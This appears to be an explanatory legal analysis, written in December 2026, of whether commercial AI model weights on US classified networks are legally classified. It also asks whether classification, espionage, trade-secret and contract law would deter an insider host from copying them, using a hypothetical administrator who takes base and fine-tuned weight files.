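# Are AI model weights on classified US networks legally secret, and does the law deter the people who host them?

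## What are commercial AI weights doing on classified networks, and who there could copy them?

Since 2024, US defense and intelligence agencies have run commercial AI models on classified networks, which the government keeps separate from the public internet and reserves for secret information. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google built these models at great expense for general sale, and they guard them closely. Users on a network with no outside connection cannot send questions to a company's servers, so the model has to be stored inside the network, as files on machines that the developer does not control. Some of the people who run those machines could copy the files.

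That raises two questions under federal law as of December 2026. The first is whether the weights are classified information, either because of where they are stored or because of what the government has trained them on. The second is whether the legal penalties for copying them are enough to deter someone who would otherwise do it. Few statutes or regulations mention AI models, so much of the answer comes from applying general rules.

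### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a very long calculation. It turns text into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, which are stored in large tables, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running it over enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting each weight slightly to improve the predictions. The program that does the multiplying is short and much of it is common knowledge, so most of what the developer paid for is in the weights.

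Anyone who copies the weights can therefore run the model or train it further without the developer's permission, if they also have enough suitable chips and a description of how the tables fit together, which is usually in a small file stored beside the weights. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying leaves the original in place, so it may go unnoticed.

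Base weights are the weights as the developer delivers them, before any training on the government's data. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more specialized set of examples, such as intelligence reports, to produce fine-tuned weights. Full fine-tuning can change every number in the model and creates a second set of files as big as the first.

Training an adapter costs less, because it leaves the base weights alone and stores the changes in a small separate file. In a common method, low-rank adaptation, the model uses W + BA in place of a table of weights W, where B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A B of 4,096 by 16 and an A of 16 by 4,096 together hold about 131,000, less than one percent of that. The adapter does nothing without the matching base weights, but it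 contains whatever the model learned from the government's data, while the base file remains exactly what the developer shipped. That separation will matter once the Pentagon carries out its plan to have models trained on classified data.

### Classified networks and the people on them

An executive order sets three levels of classification according to the harm officials expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see information up to a given level. To see any of it, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, meaning duties that require that particular information. Special access programs limit access further.

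A company must also obtain a facility clearance before its staff can do classified work. Anthropic received a Top Secret one after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

Networks go through their own approval, often called accreditation. An official reviews a system's security and authorizes it to handle information up to a certain level. The Pentagon's main network for Secret information is SIPRNet, and the one for Top Secret is JWICS. James Mazol, deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the department would spread frontier models (the most capable ones) to both networks and to special access programs (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

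The Pentagon grades the hosting of cloud services, where a company rents out computing, by Impact Level. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 covers information up to Secret. The ceiling for Level 7 is less clear. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, also puts it at Secret, but people in the industry commonly use the label for systems above Secret, which fits better with Mazol's plans for JWICS.

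Need-to-know rules work well enough for analysts, since they limit which reports an analyst may open, but they are a weak control on system administrators. Administrators patch the servers and back up the disks, so they can often copy files whose contents have nothing to do with their jobs.

### How the models got there

Anthropic was first. In November 2024 it joined with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) to provide its Claude models to US intelligence and defense agencies (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The agencies used Claude through Palantir's software, which ran on Amazon's cloud at Impact Level 6 (*Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS*). From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, which refuses less often when a user gives it classified material. Anthropic limited access to people who work in classified environments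 (*Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*). Although Claude Gov is customized, its weights are still base weights if Anthropic customized it without government data.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). The awards were other transaction agreements, which are flexible federal contracts that fall outside most procurement rules. The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, its article on the documents, describes how the companies agreed to build prototypes and the Pentagon hoped for "iterative refinement" of their models for work such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. Those prototypes became the basis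 of tools now used across the classified networks.

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive explained the refusal on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), where he also said that Anthropic had been the first frontier company on the government's classified networks. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, Scientific American reported, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks.

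The Pentagon added more suppliers on May 1, 2026, when it signed agreements covering Impact Levels 6 and 7 with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection. Reflection is a startup that makes open-source models, and nobody needs to steal base weights that a developer has already published. When a developer keeps the weights of its best models private, as OpenAI and Google do, each new classified deployment puts a copy in one more place.

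Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that by September 10 about 90% of the classified work that had relied on Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers, and that the rest was due to move by the end of that month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him saying that the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and intelligence, had switched months earlier. Its users now have ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Moving work off a model does not delete its files, though, and any Claude weights left on a disk or a backup are as easy to copy as before.

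The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims against the blacklisting on August 27. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's action in a separate case on September 25 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Michael had said that the two cases rested on different laws and that the appeals case was the more important one.

In autumn 2026, the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, after the president ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The office's head, Cameron Stanley, said that existing programs and partnerships would continue. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found on November 24 that the office's website now names only two officials, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs Maven. As of early December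 2026, the Pentagon has agreements to run several competing developers' models on classified networks, and outsiders can find out less than before about who is responsible for the systems.

### Who holds administrator access

The main risk of copying comes from people with administrator access, who can read, change and copy whatever is on a machine. They are far fewer than the users. On any network, users only type questions and read answers, while the weights stay on the server, so the number of users is a poor guide to the risk. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, has had 1.7 million users, but it serves an unclassified network.

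The developer is usually not among the people who could copy the weights. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic told an appeals court it had no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them. The government had argued otherwise when it blacklisted the company, but then backed away, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated Anthropic's lack of backdoor access as undisputed. Claude Gov does record a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. These findings concern how agencies use the model, not theft. Still, a company that cannot see its model being used presumably cannot see an administrator copying the files. It has to rely on the host, the agency or company that runs the computers.

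There are three main kinds of host. The exact division of administrator rights on classified systems is not public, but ordinary hosting practice is a fair guide to it.

In a government data center, the agency runs its own machines. The administrators may be service members, civil servants, or contractor employees with clearances. Anyone with full control of the server that runs the model can normally access the weights.

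A cloud provider's classified region is a group of data centers that a company such as AWS sets aside for classified work. The provider's cleared employees control the hardware and the software closest to it, while the agency's administrators control the agency's account. Who can copy the weights depends on how the agency gets the model. If the provider offers it as a finished service, the agency sends prompts and receives text, and only the provider's staff can access the weights. If the agency or its contractor loads the weights into storage that it rents, its administrators can copy them too. OpenAI limited its agreement with the Pentagon to cloud deployment, which rules out giving the Pentagon a copy to run on its own equipment.

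An integrator is a contractor that combines several companies' products into one system, as Palantir did with Claude. Different organizations run different layers of such a system. In the 2024 arrangement, Palantir's employees would run the platform, Amazon's would run the cloud beneath it, and the agency would manage its own users. Whether Palantir's administrators could copy Claude's weights, or only pass requests to the model, depends on where each company's service ends.

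Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk, but in an ordinary setup the machine has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator with full control of that machine may be able to read them then. Some newer chips can shield data in memory even from administrators, so a host that uses them has to trust fewer people.

Developers sometimes have their own staff on site too. The Intercept found that OpenAI's contract amendment of February 27, 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at its combatant commands. Those engineers may come close to the weights, but they owe duties directly to the company that employs them and owns the weights. A host insider, someone who works for the host and has access to the weights through their job, may never have signed anything with the developer.

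### An administrator with two files

Suppose an administrator with a Secret clearance works for a contractor that maintains servers on a Secret network, where an agency runs a commercial model under license. The administrator copies two files onto a private drive without permission and takes the drive home.

File (a) holds the base weights as the developer delivered them. File (b) holds a complete set of fine-tuned weights, which the agency made by training the same model on Secret intelligence reports. If the agency had made an adapter instead, file (b) would be small, and the administrator would need file (a) to use it.

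The administrator's plans for the drive are unspecified for now. Keeping it in a drawer, selling it to a rival company and giving it to a foreign government can lead to quite different charges. Four bodies of law are relevant to the two copies.

| Body of law | What it turns on | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Whether an authorized official's decision makes the file classified | The agency, which can withdraw the clearance; federal prosecutors, where a criminal statute protects classified information |
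| Espionage | Whether the file contains national defense information, a category that courts define | Federal prosecutors |
| Trade secrets | Whether the file has value because it is secret, and whether its owner took reasonable measures to protect it | Federal prosecutors; the owner, in a civil suit |
| Contract | Whether someone promised not to copy or disclose the file | Whoever received the promise: the employer, the agency or the developer |

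## Do base weights become classified when they are loaded onto a classified network?

The base weights, file (a) in the example, would most likely stay unclassified, although the host would have to treat the disk that stores them as Secret. Information becomes classified when an official with the proper authority decides that it needs protection, and copying a file onto a Secret server is not such a decision. Federal agencies have published very little about the status of AI weights, so this answer comes from rules they wrote with documents and ordinary software in mind.

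### The rules in force

Congress has left most classification policy to the president, who sets it by executive order. President Obama signed the current order, Executive Order 13526, in December 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification across the government, implements the order through a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 2001. The Department of Defense applies both through its own manual, *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012), which it revised in January 2025.

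There is no public sign that President Trump replaced or amended the order in 2026. ISOO cited it as the governing authority in March, and the regulations for cleared contractors still relied on it in July. In September, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* said that executive orders still govern almost all classification, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception, and urged Congress to take over setting the rules.

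### Four conditions

Under section 1.1 of the order, an official may classify information for the first time only if all of these are true:

1. The official is an original classification authority, meaning someone with written power to make such decisions.
2. The government owns or controls the information, or it is information "produced by or for" the government.
3. It falls into at least one of eight subject categories.
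4. The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The order reserves original classification decisions for the president, the vice president, agency heads, officials whom the president designates, and officials who receive the authority from them in writing, by name or position. The Department of Defense manual bars contractors from making these decisions. An Amazon or Palantir engineer therefore cannot classify a model by installing it on a Secret server, and neither can a government administrator who lacks the written authority.

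Most classified material instead gets its status through derivative classification, when someone marks a new document because it restates information that is already classified. ISOO counted 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. ISOO has not published government-wide counts since. Derivative classification is very important for weights trained on classified data, but base weights restate no classified source, so someone would have to make an original decision to classify them.

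Under the Pentagon's manual, an agency can't avoid this with a simple policy that everything on SIPRNet is Secret. Staff who apply derivative markings must work from a classification guide, a marked source document or similar guidance, and may not rely on memory or on "general rules" about broad classes of information.

An agency could have made an original classification decision about a model without telling the public, but the companies involved would normally know. *§ 117.13 Classification*, part of the federal regulation for cleared contractors, requires an agency that awards a classified contract to give the contractor a specification that identifies the classified elements of the work. That specification is the first place for a developer or host to check whether an agency has classified a set of weights.

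The subject categories are broad enough to cover frontier models fairly easily. They include scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, and the capabilities of systems relating to national security. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order from June 2026, describes advanced AI capabilities as raising "new national security considerations", which would help an official argue that a model falls within these categories.

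The damage is also easy to describe. A foreign government that obtained the weights could run the model without the company monitoring its use, train it to stop refusing requests, and search it for weaknesses that would also work against the copies US agencies use. That argument fails for a model whose developer has already published the weights, since another disclosure would give an adversary nothing new. It is much stronger for a model offered only as an online service, because customers can ask the model questions but cannot examine its weights.

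Information about a model can be classified even if the model's weights are not. The White House order also told several agencies to set up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. An agency could classify a finding that a certain model can break into a certain kind of military system without classifying the weights.

The order also bars officials from classifying information to restrain competition, or to withhold information that does not need protection for national security. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, it must stay unclassified. So an agency could not properly classify a company's weights just to give an expensive product stronger legal protection against theft.

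### Does the government "control" the weights it hosts?

The hardest condition to meet is that the government must own the information, control it, or have produced it or had it produced. A developer that licenses a model to an agency normally keeps ownership of it. The developer also produced the weights, and if it trained the model for general sale, it did not produce them for the government in any ordinary sense. The remaining way to meet the condition is for the government to control the weights.

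In the everyday sense, the agency controls its copy. The files sit on its network, behind its guards, and its officials decide who can log in. The developer may have no access, as was the case with Anthropic's models. These facts are the best starting point for an argument that base weights can be classified. An official could argue that the order lists control separately from ownership to cover valuable things that the government holds but does not own.

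The order does not define control, but ISOO's regulation does. The eCFR's *Subpart I—Reporting and Definitions* defines it as "the authority of the agency that originates information", or of its successor, to regulate access to that information. Delivered weights fit this definition poorly. An agency that received a model from Google or OpenAI did not originate it. The agency can also regulate access only to the copy in its custody, while the developer keeps other copies of the same weights and decides who may use them.

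The regulations of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence repeat the definition and cite Part 2001 as its source, as the copy on FindLaw shows.

The CIA defines control more broadly. The eCFR's *§ 1908.02 Definitions* and a parallel rule, CustomsMobile's *§ 1911.2*, define it as ownership, or as the CIA's authority under a federal statute or privilege to regulate official or public access to records. Neither definition mentions who originated the record, which helps the argument for classification. The CIA could cite its statutory duties to protect intelligence sources and methods to claim authority over any record that bears on them, including a model that a company built. But each definition applies only to the part of the CIA's regulations in which it appears. Even there, the agency's authority must come from a statute or privilege, and storing the file on a server doesn't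 create that authority.

Rules about companies' own research also favor the developer. The Pentagon's manual deals with independent research and development, which is roughly research that a contractor pursues on its own initiative and not because a contract requires it. If the company did the work without access to related classified information, the government may not classify the results unless one of two things happens:

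- The government first acquires a proprietary interest in the information.
- The company asks the government to classify the information, in which case it can keep ownership.

A general-purpose model that a company trained with its own money looks like independent research under this rule. An ordinary license to run the model is probably not a proprietary interest, though an agency with broad rights to modify and share the weights might claim to have one.

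The contractor regulation is stricter still. Under eCFR § 117.13, information that a company originates outside a classified contract is eligible for classification only if it incorporates classified information the company had already received and has the required connection to the government. Base weights fail the first test whatever "control" means. The regulation is not fully consistent with the Pentagon's manual, under which a company may volunteer research that contains nothing classified, but both lead to the same result for a developer that has not volunteered its weights.

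NASA's rules suggest that the government's possession of a company's information does not bring that information under government jurisdiction. NASA may examine a company's proprietary information to see whether it would merit classification. If NASA declines to support the company's proposal but thinks that classification would be appropriate "if it were under Government jurisdiction", officials should explain to the company why it ought to safeguard the material (CustomsMobile's *§ 1203.405*). NASA already has the proposal at that point, but it advises the company instead of classifying the information.

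The argument for classification is stronger for a model such as Claude Gov, which Anthropic adapted for national security customers. Information that a company produces for the government meets the condition no matter who owns it. Anthropic has also had a facility clearance. If its staff used related classified information while adapting the model, the manual's protection for independent research would no longer apply. The Pentagon's prototype agreements with the AI companies also seem closer to commissioned work than to an off-the-shelf purchase.

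Even so, a developer can make a version for a group of customers without making it on their orders. "Produced for" naturally describes a version whose training an agency specified and paid for. It fits poorly if the developer adapted its own product at its own expense and then offered it for sale. The contracts that could settle this are mostly secret or heavily redacted.

An official who interpreted "control" broadly might also avoid being overruled, because the order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court against the government. A contractor that disagrees with a classification has to complain to the agency first, and can appeal to an interagency panel if it gets no answer within 120 days. The order's text fairly clearly favors developers of general-purpose models, but they have few ways to make an agency follow it.

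### An unclassified file on a Secret disk

People may have to handle an object as though it were classified even when the information on it is not. For example, many computers on Secret networks run Microsoft Windows, which is not classified, but nobody may take those computers home.

The marking rules show that a document or drive can hold both classified and unclassified information. The order requires a classified document to show its level, who classified it, the agency, the reason, and the date or event that will end the classification. It must also mark which portions are classified, so an unclassified paragraph in a Secret report remains unclassified. Part 2001 and the second volume of the Pentagon's manual apply the same principles to electronic files and storage media. The label on a removable drive shows the highest classification level of anything stored on it. The government also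 has a standard label for unclassified media, for use in offices that handle both classified and unclassified information.

The contractor regulation's rule on email comes close to directly addressing whether location makes a file classified. If a contractor's employee uses a classified system to send a message that contains nothing classified but has a classified attachment, the message is not a derivatively classified document. It carries the attachment's marking because the two travel together. Base weights on a Secret server are in a similar position to that message, and the users' prompts and intelligence reports stored nearby are like the attachment. This is only an analogy, but it would be odd if a message written on a Secret network could be free of classified information and a file that a company produced elsewhere could not.

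Rules for storage media are strict because a drive may hold data that no one knows is there. When someone connects a writable drive to a Secret computer, the computer may write things to the drive that users cannot see, such as a temporary file or a fragment of a deleted report. Security officers therefore usually treat the drive as Secret until they have good reason not to, even if the person meant to copy only an unclassified file. To move an unclassified file off the network, an authorized person checks it and transfers it by an approved method.

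That uncertainty is unusually easy to resolve for base weights, because running a model does not change them. Each question produces temporary numbers in the computer's memory, and the software may log questions and answers, but none of this is written to the weight files. A security officer can confirm this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. If the hash of the network's copy matches the hash of the developer's original, the two files are identical for all practical purposes, and the Secret prompts run through the model have added nothing to the weights.

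The Department of Defense's rules for disposing of AI systems are not evidence that model weights are classified. Its *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) lists a model's weights, data, test results and software containers among the things staff must account for when they dispose of a system. Staff must also follow the National Security Agency's manual for wiping and destroying storage devices. The guide's stated reason is that AI systems have contact with large amounts of data, some of it sensitive, so the precaution covers the equipment and everything on it. The guide expressly does not address questions about different classification levels, except to point users of the most sensitive intelligence to existing policy.

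The difference matters for the administrator who takes file (a) home. The order forbids removing classified information from official premises without authorization. It also requires agencies to set procedures for the computer systems that hold such information. Employees and contractors who break those procedures knowingly, willfully or negligently can be suspended without pay, dismissed or denied access to classified information. The administrator could therefore lose both clearance and job for plugging a private drive into a Secret server and leaving with the drive, even if everything on it was unclassified.

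To prove that the administrator took classified information, prosecutors would also need to show that a valid decision had classified the weights, or that something else copied with them was classified. An insider in a hurry might copy a whole directory, including logs of Secret prompts or a configuration file that names a classified program. A case based on those files could be easier to prove than one based on the weights, even though the weights would be the reason for the theft.

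Storage on a classified network gives unclassified weights some practical protection. The Department of the Air Force's *DoDM5200.01V1_DAFMAN16-1404V1* (2022), its edition of the Pentagon's manual, makes the Pentagon's chief information officer responsible for technical measures against unauthorized copying of classified data, and for detecting unusual patterns of downloading and removal. The duty covers only classified data, but software that monitors a Secret server for abnormal transfers would presumably flag two terabytes leaving it, even if the file was unclassified.

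### ISOO's notice on AI

ISOO had an opportunity to address weights on March 30, 2026, when it issued Notice 2026-01 on the use of classified and other sensitive government information with AI. The notice is about what people put into AI systems. ISOO (2026) prohibits agency personnel from entering classified information, or the sensitive category called controlled unclassified information, into an AI system in any of these situations:

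- The system has a connection to the internet.
- It connects to infrastructure outside the agency's control.
- It connects to any other environment that lacks approval for classified information or does not meet the standards for the controlled unclassified kind.

The notice also sorts AI systems into "open" and "closed" ones. An open system takes in new information as it runs and may change its behavior as a result, such as a chatbot that learns from its users. A closed system keeps the same logic until developers or administrators deliberately change it. ISOO's example is a pre-trained model with no updates or only planned ones. A mixed type can draw on outside information but does not use or pass on what a user enters beyond the session or a boundary that the administrator sets. These categories do not depend on whether a developer has published the weights.

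A base model that an agency installs and does not modify is closest to the closed type. The match is imperfect because ISOO describes closed systems as giving consistent outputs for identical inputs, and a language model's output is usually partly random. But the weights stay fixed, which is what matters for classification.

ISOO comes closest to discussing weights when it notes that an open system may update its "internal parameters", the numbers that make up a model, as new information arrives. It does not say whether those numbers would become classified if classified prompts changed them, or whether a model becomes classified by being on an approved network. It advises agencies to have their classification staff, security officers and technical staff assess each system together, and to update their own policies.

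The notice's silence on this point is ambiguous. If ISOO believed that every model on SIPRNet was classified, a notice on AI and classified information would have been the obvious place to tell the agencies that host them. But the notice is only a few pages long and deals mainly with careless disclosure by users. The safest reading is that it leaves the order's ordinary conditions in place.

### Other ways in which base weights could be secret by law

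Even if storing base weights on a classified network doesn't make them classified, the law could make them secret in four other ways. None of these strictly requires the government to own the weights.

| Route | Must the government own the weights? | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Original classification of a purpose-built model | No, if a company produced them for the government or an agency controls them | A decision by an original classification authority |
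| Classification by compilation | No, on the same terms | A decision that the combined information reveals something its parts do not |
| Restricted Data | No | Protected nuclear information in the weights; no new decision |
| Patent secrecy order | No | A patent application that discloses the weights |

An intelligence agency might pay a company to train a model to find flaws in foreign military networks, using only unclassified data. An official could classify the weights because the company produced them for the government, their subject clearly relates to national security, and the official could easily describe the harm if the target country obtained them. The weights would be classified from the moment the official made that decision, whatever network they were stored on. The official would also have to set an end date, normally no more than ten years away, or up to 25 if the sensitivity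 of the information requires it.

A developer can start this process itself. If a contractor believes it has created something that needs classification, the order requires it to protect the material and send it to the appropriate agency, which has 30 days to decide. Until then, the contractor regulation requires the company to mark the material as awaiting a determination. A developer whose new model proved very good at weapons design might choose this route, but the agency could classify the model only if it found that all four conditions held.

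An official may classify a **compilation** of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that none of the items reveals alone, and if it meets the order's other standards. Intelligence agencies worry about this a great deal because an adversary can sometimes work out a secret by combining public information. The rule seems a natural fit for language models, which learn from billions of pages of public text and can connect facts that no single author put together.

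The compilation rule fits weights poorly, though. The order defines a compilation as an aggregation of unclassified items that already existed. Weights are new numbers that the developer computed from such items, and most of the items cannot be recovered from them. An official would also have to identify the relationship that the weights reveal, which is difficult when nobody can find it by inspecting the numbers. And a compilation has to meet the order's usual standards, so the problem of ownership and control applies here too.

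Classification by compilation is more plausible for the material around the weights than for the weights themselves. A list of which models an agency runs, on which servers and for which operations, could reveal a classified program even if each entry looked harmless. An administrator who copied the weights with their folder names and settings might also copy some of that information.

**Restricted Data.** Nuclear secrets follow different rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials that fuel them, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. This data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever created it, under what is known as the "born secret" doctrine. Executive Order 13526 does not change this rule, and the regulation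 for contractors notes that the Department of Energy may classify Restricted Data that a private party generated.

The best-known test of the doctrine was *United States v. Progressive* in 1979. Howard Morland, a writer, had figured out how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive* magazine planned to print his article. The government sued to stop it. It conceded that the science was in the public domain, but argued that the danger was in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A federal district judge granted a preliminary injunction, with some apprehension. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the doctrine is constitutional when applied to private people working from public information.

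In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson apply the doctrine to language models. They argue that a model that produced instructions for a nuclear bomb might be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had pieced the instructions together from public sources as Morland did. They add that if a model's weights are published and the public could retrieve nuclear information embedded in them, the model itself, or perhaps only the weights responsible, may be secret from the moment the information was encoded. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers behind effective filters, perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

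That distinction is hard to apply to theft by an insider at the host. A filter can stop a user from receiving an answer, but it does not change what the weights contain, and the statute covers data, not access to it. The copy on the administrator's drive would also lack the filters. Under Zhang and Henderson's reasoning, stolen private weights therefore start to resemble published ones.

Ordinary base weights may not be Restricted Data at all. Much of what a model learned about nuclear weapons from public text is either guesswork or information the government declassified long ago. A model may also be able to work out a design without having stored one, much as a good physics student could. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, wrote a paper designing a bomb from public information, and the government classified it. A court would have to decide whether a model's weights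 are more like the classified paper or more like the student who was able to write it. The answer is not obvious for a model with strong scientific reasoning.

Restricted Data also carries its own penalties. According to Zhang and Henderson, people who communicate, receive or tamper with it can face fines and prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe the data will be used to do so. The judge in the *Progressive* case more or less assumed "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the information was dangerous. Zhang and Henderson suggest that developers' public warnings about nuclear risks from their own models could similarly serve as evidence.

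If a model's base weights were Restricted Data, they would have been secret in the developer's data center from the day training finished, whether or not anyone later loaded them onto a classified network. Every employee who handled them without the right clearance would have had unauthorized access. Agencies do not seem to regard commercial models this way. The Pentagon's manual requires a computer system to have specific approval to store Restricted Data, and approval for Secret information is not enough. The Pentagon plans to spread commercial models across its general classified networks, which is weak evidence that it sees them as ordinary software. The theory that base weights are Restricted Data remains possible and will become more plausible as models get better at physics, but at present it is based on one preliminary injunction and an untested analogy.

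**Patent secrecy orders** can keep an invention secret without classifying it. Defense officials can review a patent application, and if they conclude that publication would harm national security, the patent office must keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. The statute applies whether or not the government has a property interest in the invention. Under the Pentagon's manual, staff classify the application only if it contains information that warrants classification. Otherwise, they mark and protect it as controlled unclassified information if it needs safeguarding.

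A secrecy order on a patent application could cover a new training method or chip design more easily than a set of weights. A patent application explains how an invention works, and a developer can usually do that without disclosing the weights. Companies that guard their weights as trade secrets have a strong reason to leave them out, and the order would not cover weights that the application never disclosed.

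## Do weights become classified when they are trained on classified data?

On March 17, 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, as far as the public knew, commercial language models on classified networks had been used to answer questions about classified documents but had not been trained on them. Training would store some of the documents' contents in the weights.

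Weights trained on classified reports, like file (b) in the example, would very probably be classified at the level of those reports. Derivative classification rules cover classified information in a new form, and an agency trains a model on intelligence reports so that the model can use their contents. No public federal rule settles the question, and the answer is less certain if the training teaches only a skill, such as how to format a report.

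### The Pentagon's training plan

The training would happen in a data center accredited for classified projects, where a copy of a model would be paired with classified data, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. The Pentagon would still own the data, though company employees with the right clearances might see it in rare cases. Officials first wanted to see how well models did with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images (The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*). OpenAI and xAI seemed the most likely participants because both had recently signed agreements with the department (Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*).

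It is not publicly known whether training on classified data has begun. The military-tuned models that Vincent described in September 2026 were on GenAI.mil, which is unclassified. There is a better clue in one version of OpenAI's contract, which OpenAI and the Pentagon call a draft released by mistake. It lists the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI would deliver. The February 27 amendment for classified networks has the same heading, but the government blacked out everything under it (The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026)). Refinement could mean training on classified data, or only adjusting how often the model refuses.

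Some units may already do this on a smaller scale. In AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, Brandon Stackpole, a program manager at the Army's 7th Signal Command, describes a three-stage process. Engineers train a model on unclassified military text, then on classified libraries inside a system with no outside connection, and finally on feedback from cleared analysts who correct and rank its answers. Stackpole writes as if this were current practice but names no program. His account and the reports that the Pentagon's plan was new could both be true, since an agency can train an open model without involving a company like OpenAI.

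### What derivative classification covers

Under Executive Order 13526, derivative classification means putting classified information into new material and giving that material markings that match the source. The definition covers repeating or rewording the information, and also "generating in new form" what it says. An analyst who summarizes two Secret reports in a memo is doing this. So is someone who marks a document by following a security classification guide, which lists the classified facts about a program and their levels. Neither needs the written authority required to classify information originally. Copying alone is not derivative classification, because the copy keeps the original's marking.

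The phrase "generating in new form" best fits a weight file. Suppose several Secret reports give the maximum depth of a submarine. After enough training on them, the model tends to complete a sentence about the submarine's maximum depth with the right figure. The file as a whole can produce that figure even though no single weight contains it.

The order defines information as documentary material in any physical form or "knowledge that can be communicated". The first part suggests that weights, as a table of numbers, are no different from microfilm or magnetic tape, but the second suggests asking whether anyone can recover the knowledge from them.

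### Inherited level or recoverable content?

*Securing Sensitive AI* (Amaya and McDonald, 2025) argues that a model takes on the classification level of its training data, because people can sometimes work out what was in that data by questioning the model, and can learn more if they have the weights. Amaya and McDonald work for ECS, a federal contractor that sells help with this problem, and they cite no regulation. But a security officer would probably reach the same conclusion, because the rule is easy to apply and errs toward secrecy. The order also requires anyone who derives new material from classified sources to respect the original classification decisions and carry the markings forward.

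Taken literally, though, this view covers too much. Counting how often each letter appears in a thousand Secret reports produces 26 totals that come entirely from classified data but reveal nothing secret. A small model trained on the same reports to correct spelling is more like those totals than like a summary of the reports.

The other view is that whether weights are classified depends on whether someone could use them to learn something classified. The government already accepts similar reasoning for encryption. It lets secret messages cross public networks after approved encryption because an eavesdropper without the key learns nothing from them. People can't read weights directly either, but anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model and ask it questions without a key. Many models trained on classified data would therefore be classified under this test.

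The main weakness of the recoverable-content view is that the answer can change. Researchers may later find a way to extract information that testers missed, and by then an agency may have released the file.

The order's wording fits the recoverable-content view better, since it classifies information and not everything made with the help of information. Inheritance works better as a starting presumption, which an agency drops only when it has good evidence that nothing classified can be recovered from the weights. File (b) would be Secret under either view, because the agency trained it on Secret intelligence reports, presumably so that it could answer questions about their subjects. The two views give different answers for spelling correctors, translation tools and models that learned only the style of a briefing.

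### What the published guidance covers

The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department do not appear to have published any rule that assigns a classification level to weights trained on classified data. The closest guidance is about securing AI systems.

NSA (2025) issued advice on AI data security jointly with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and foreign partners. It recommends that organizations classify an AI system's inputs and outputs at the same level, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). "Classify" here has its general computer security meaning of sorting data by sensitivity. Weights are neither an input nor an output in the usual sense, but it would be strange to protect both and not the model that connects them.

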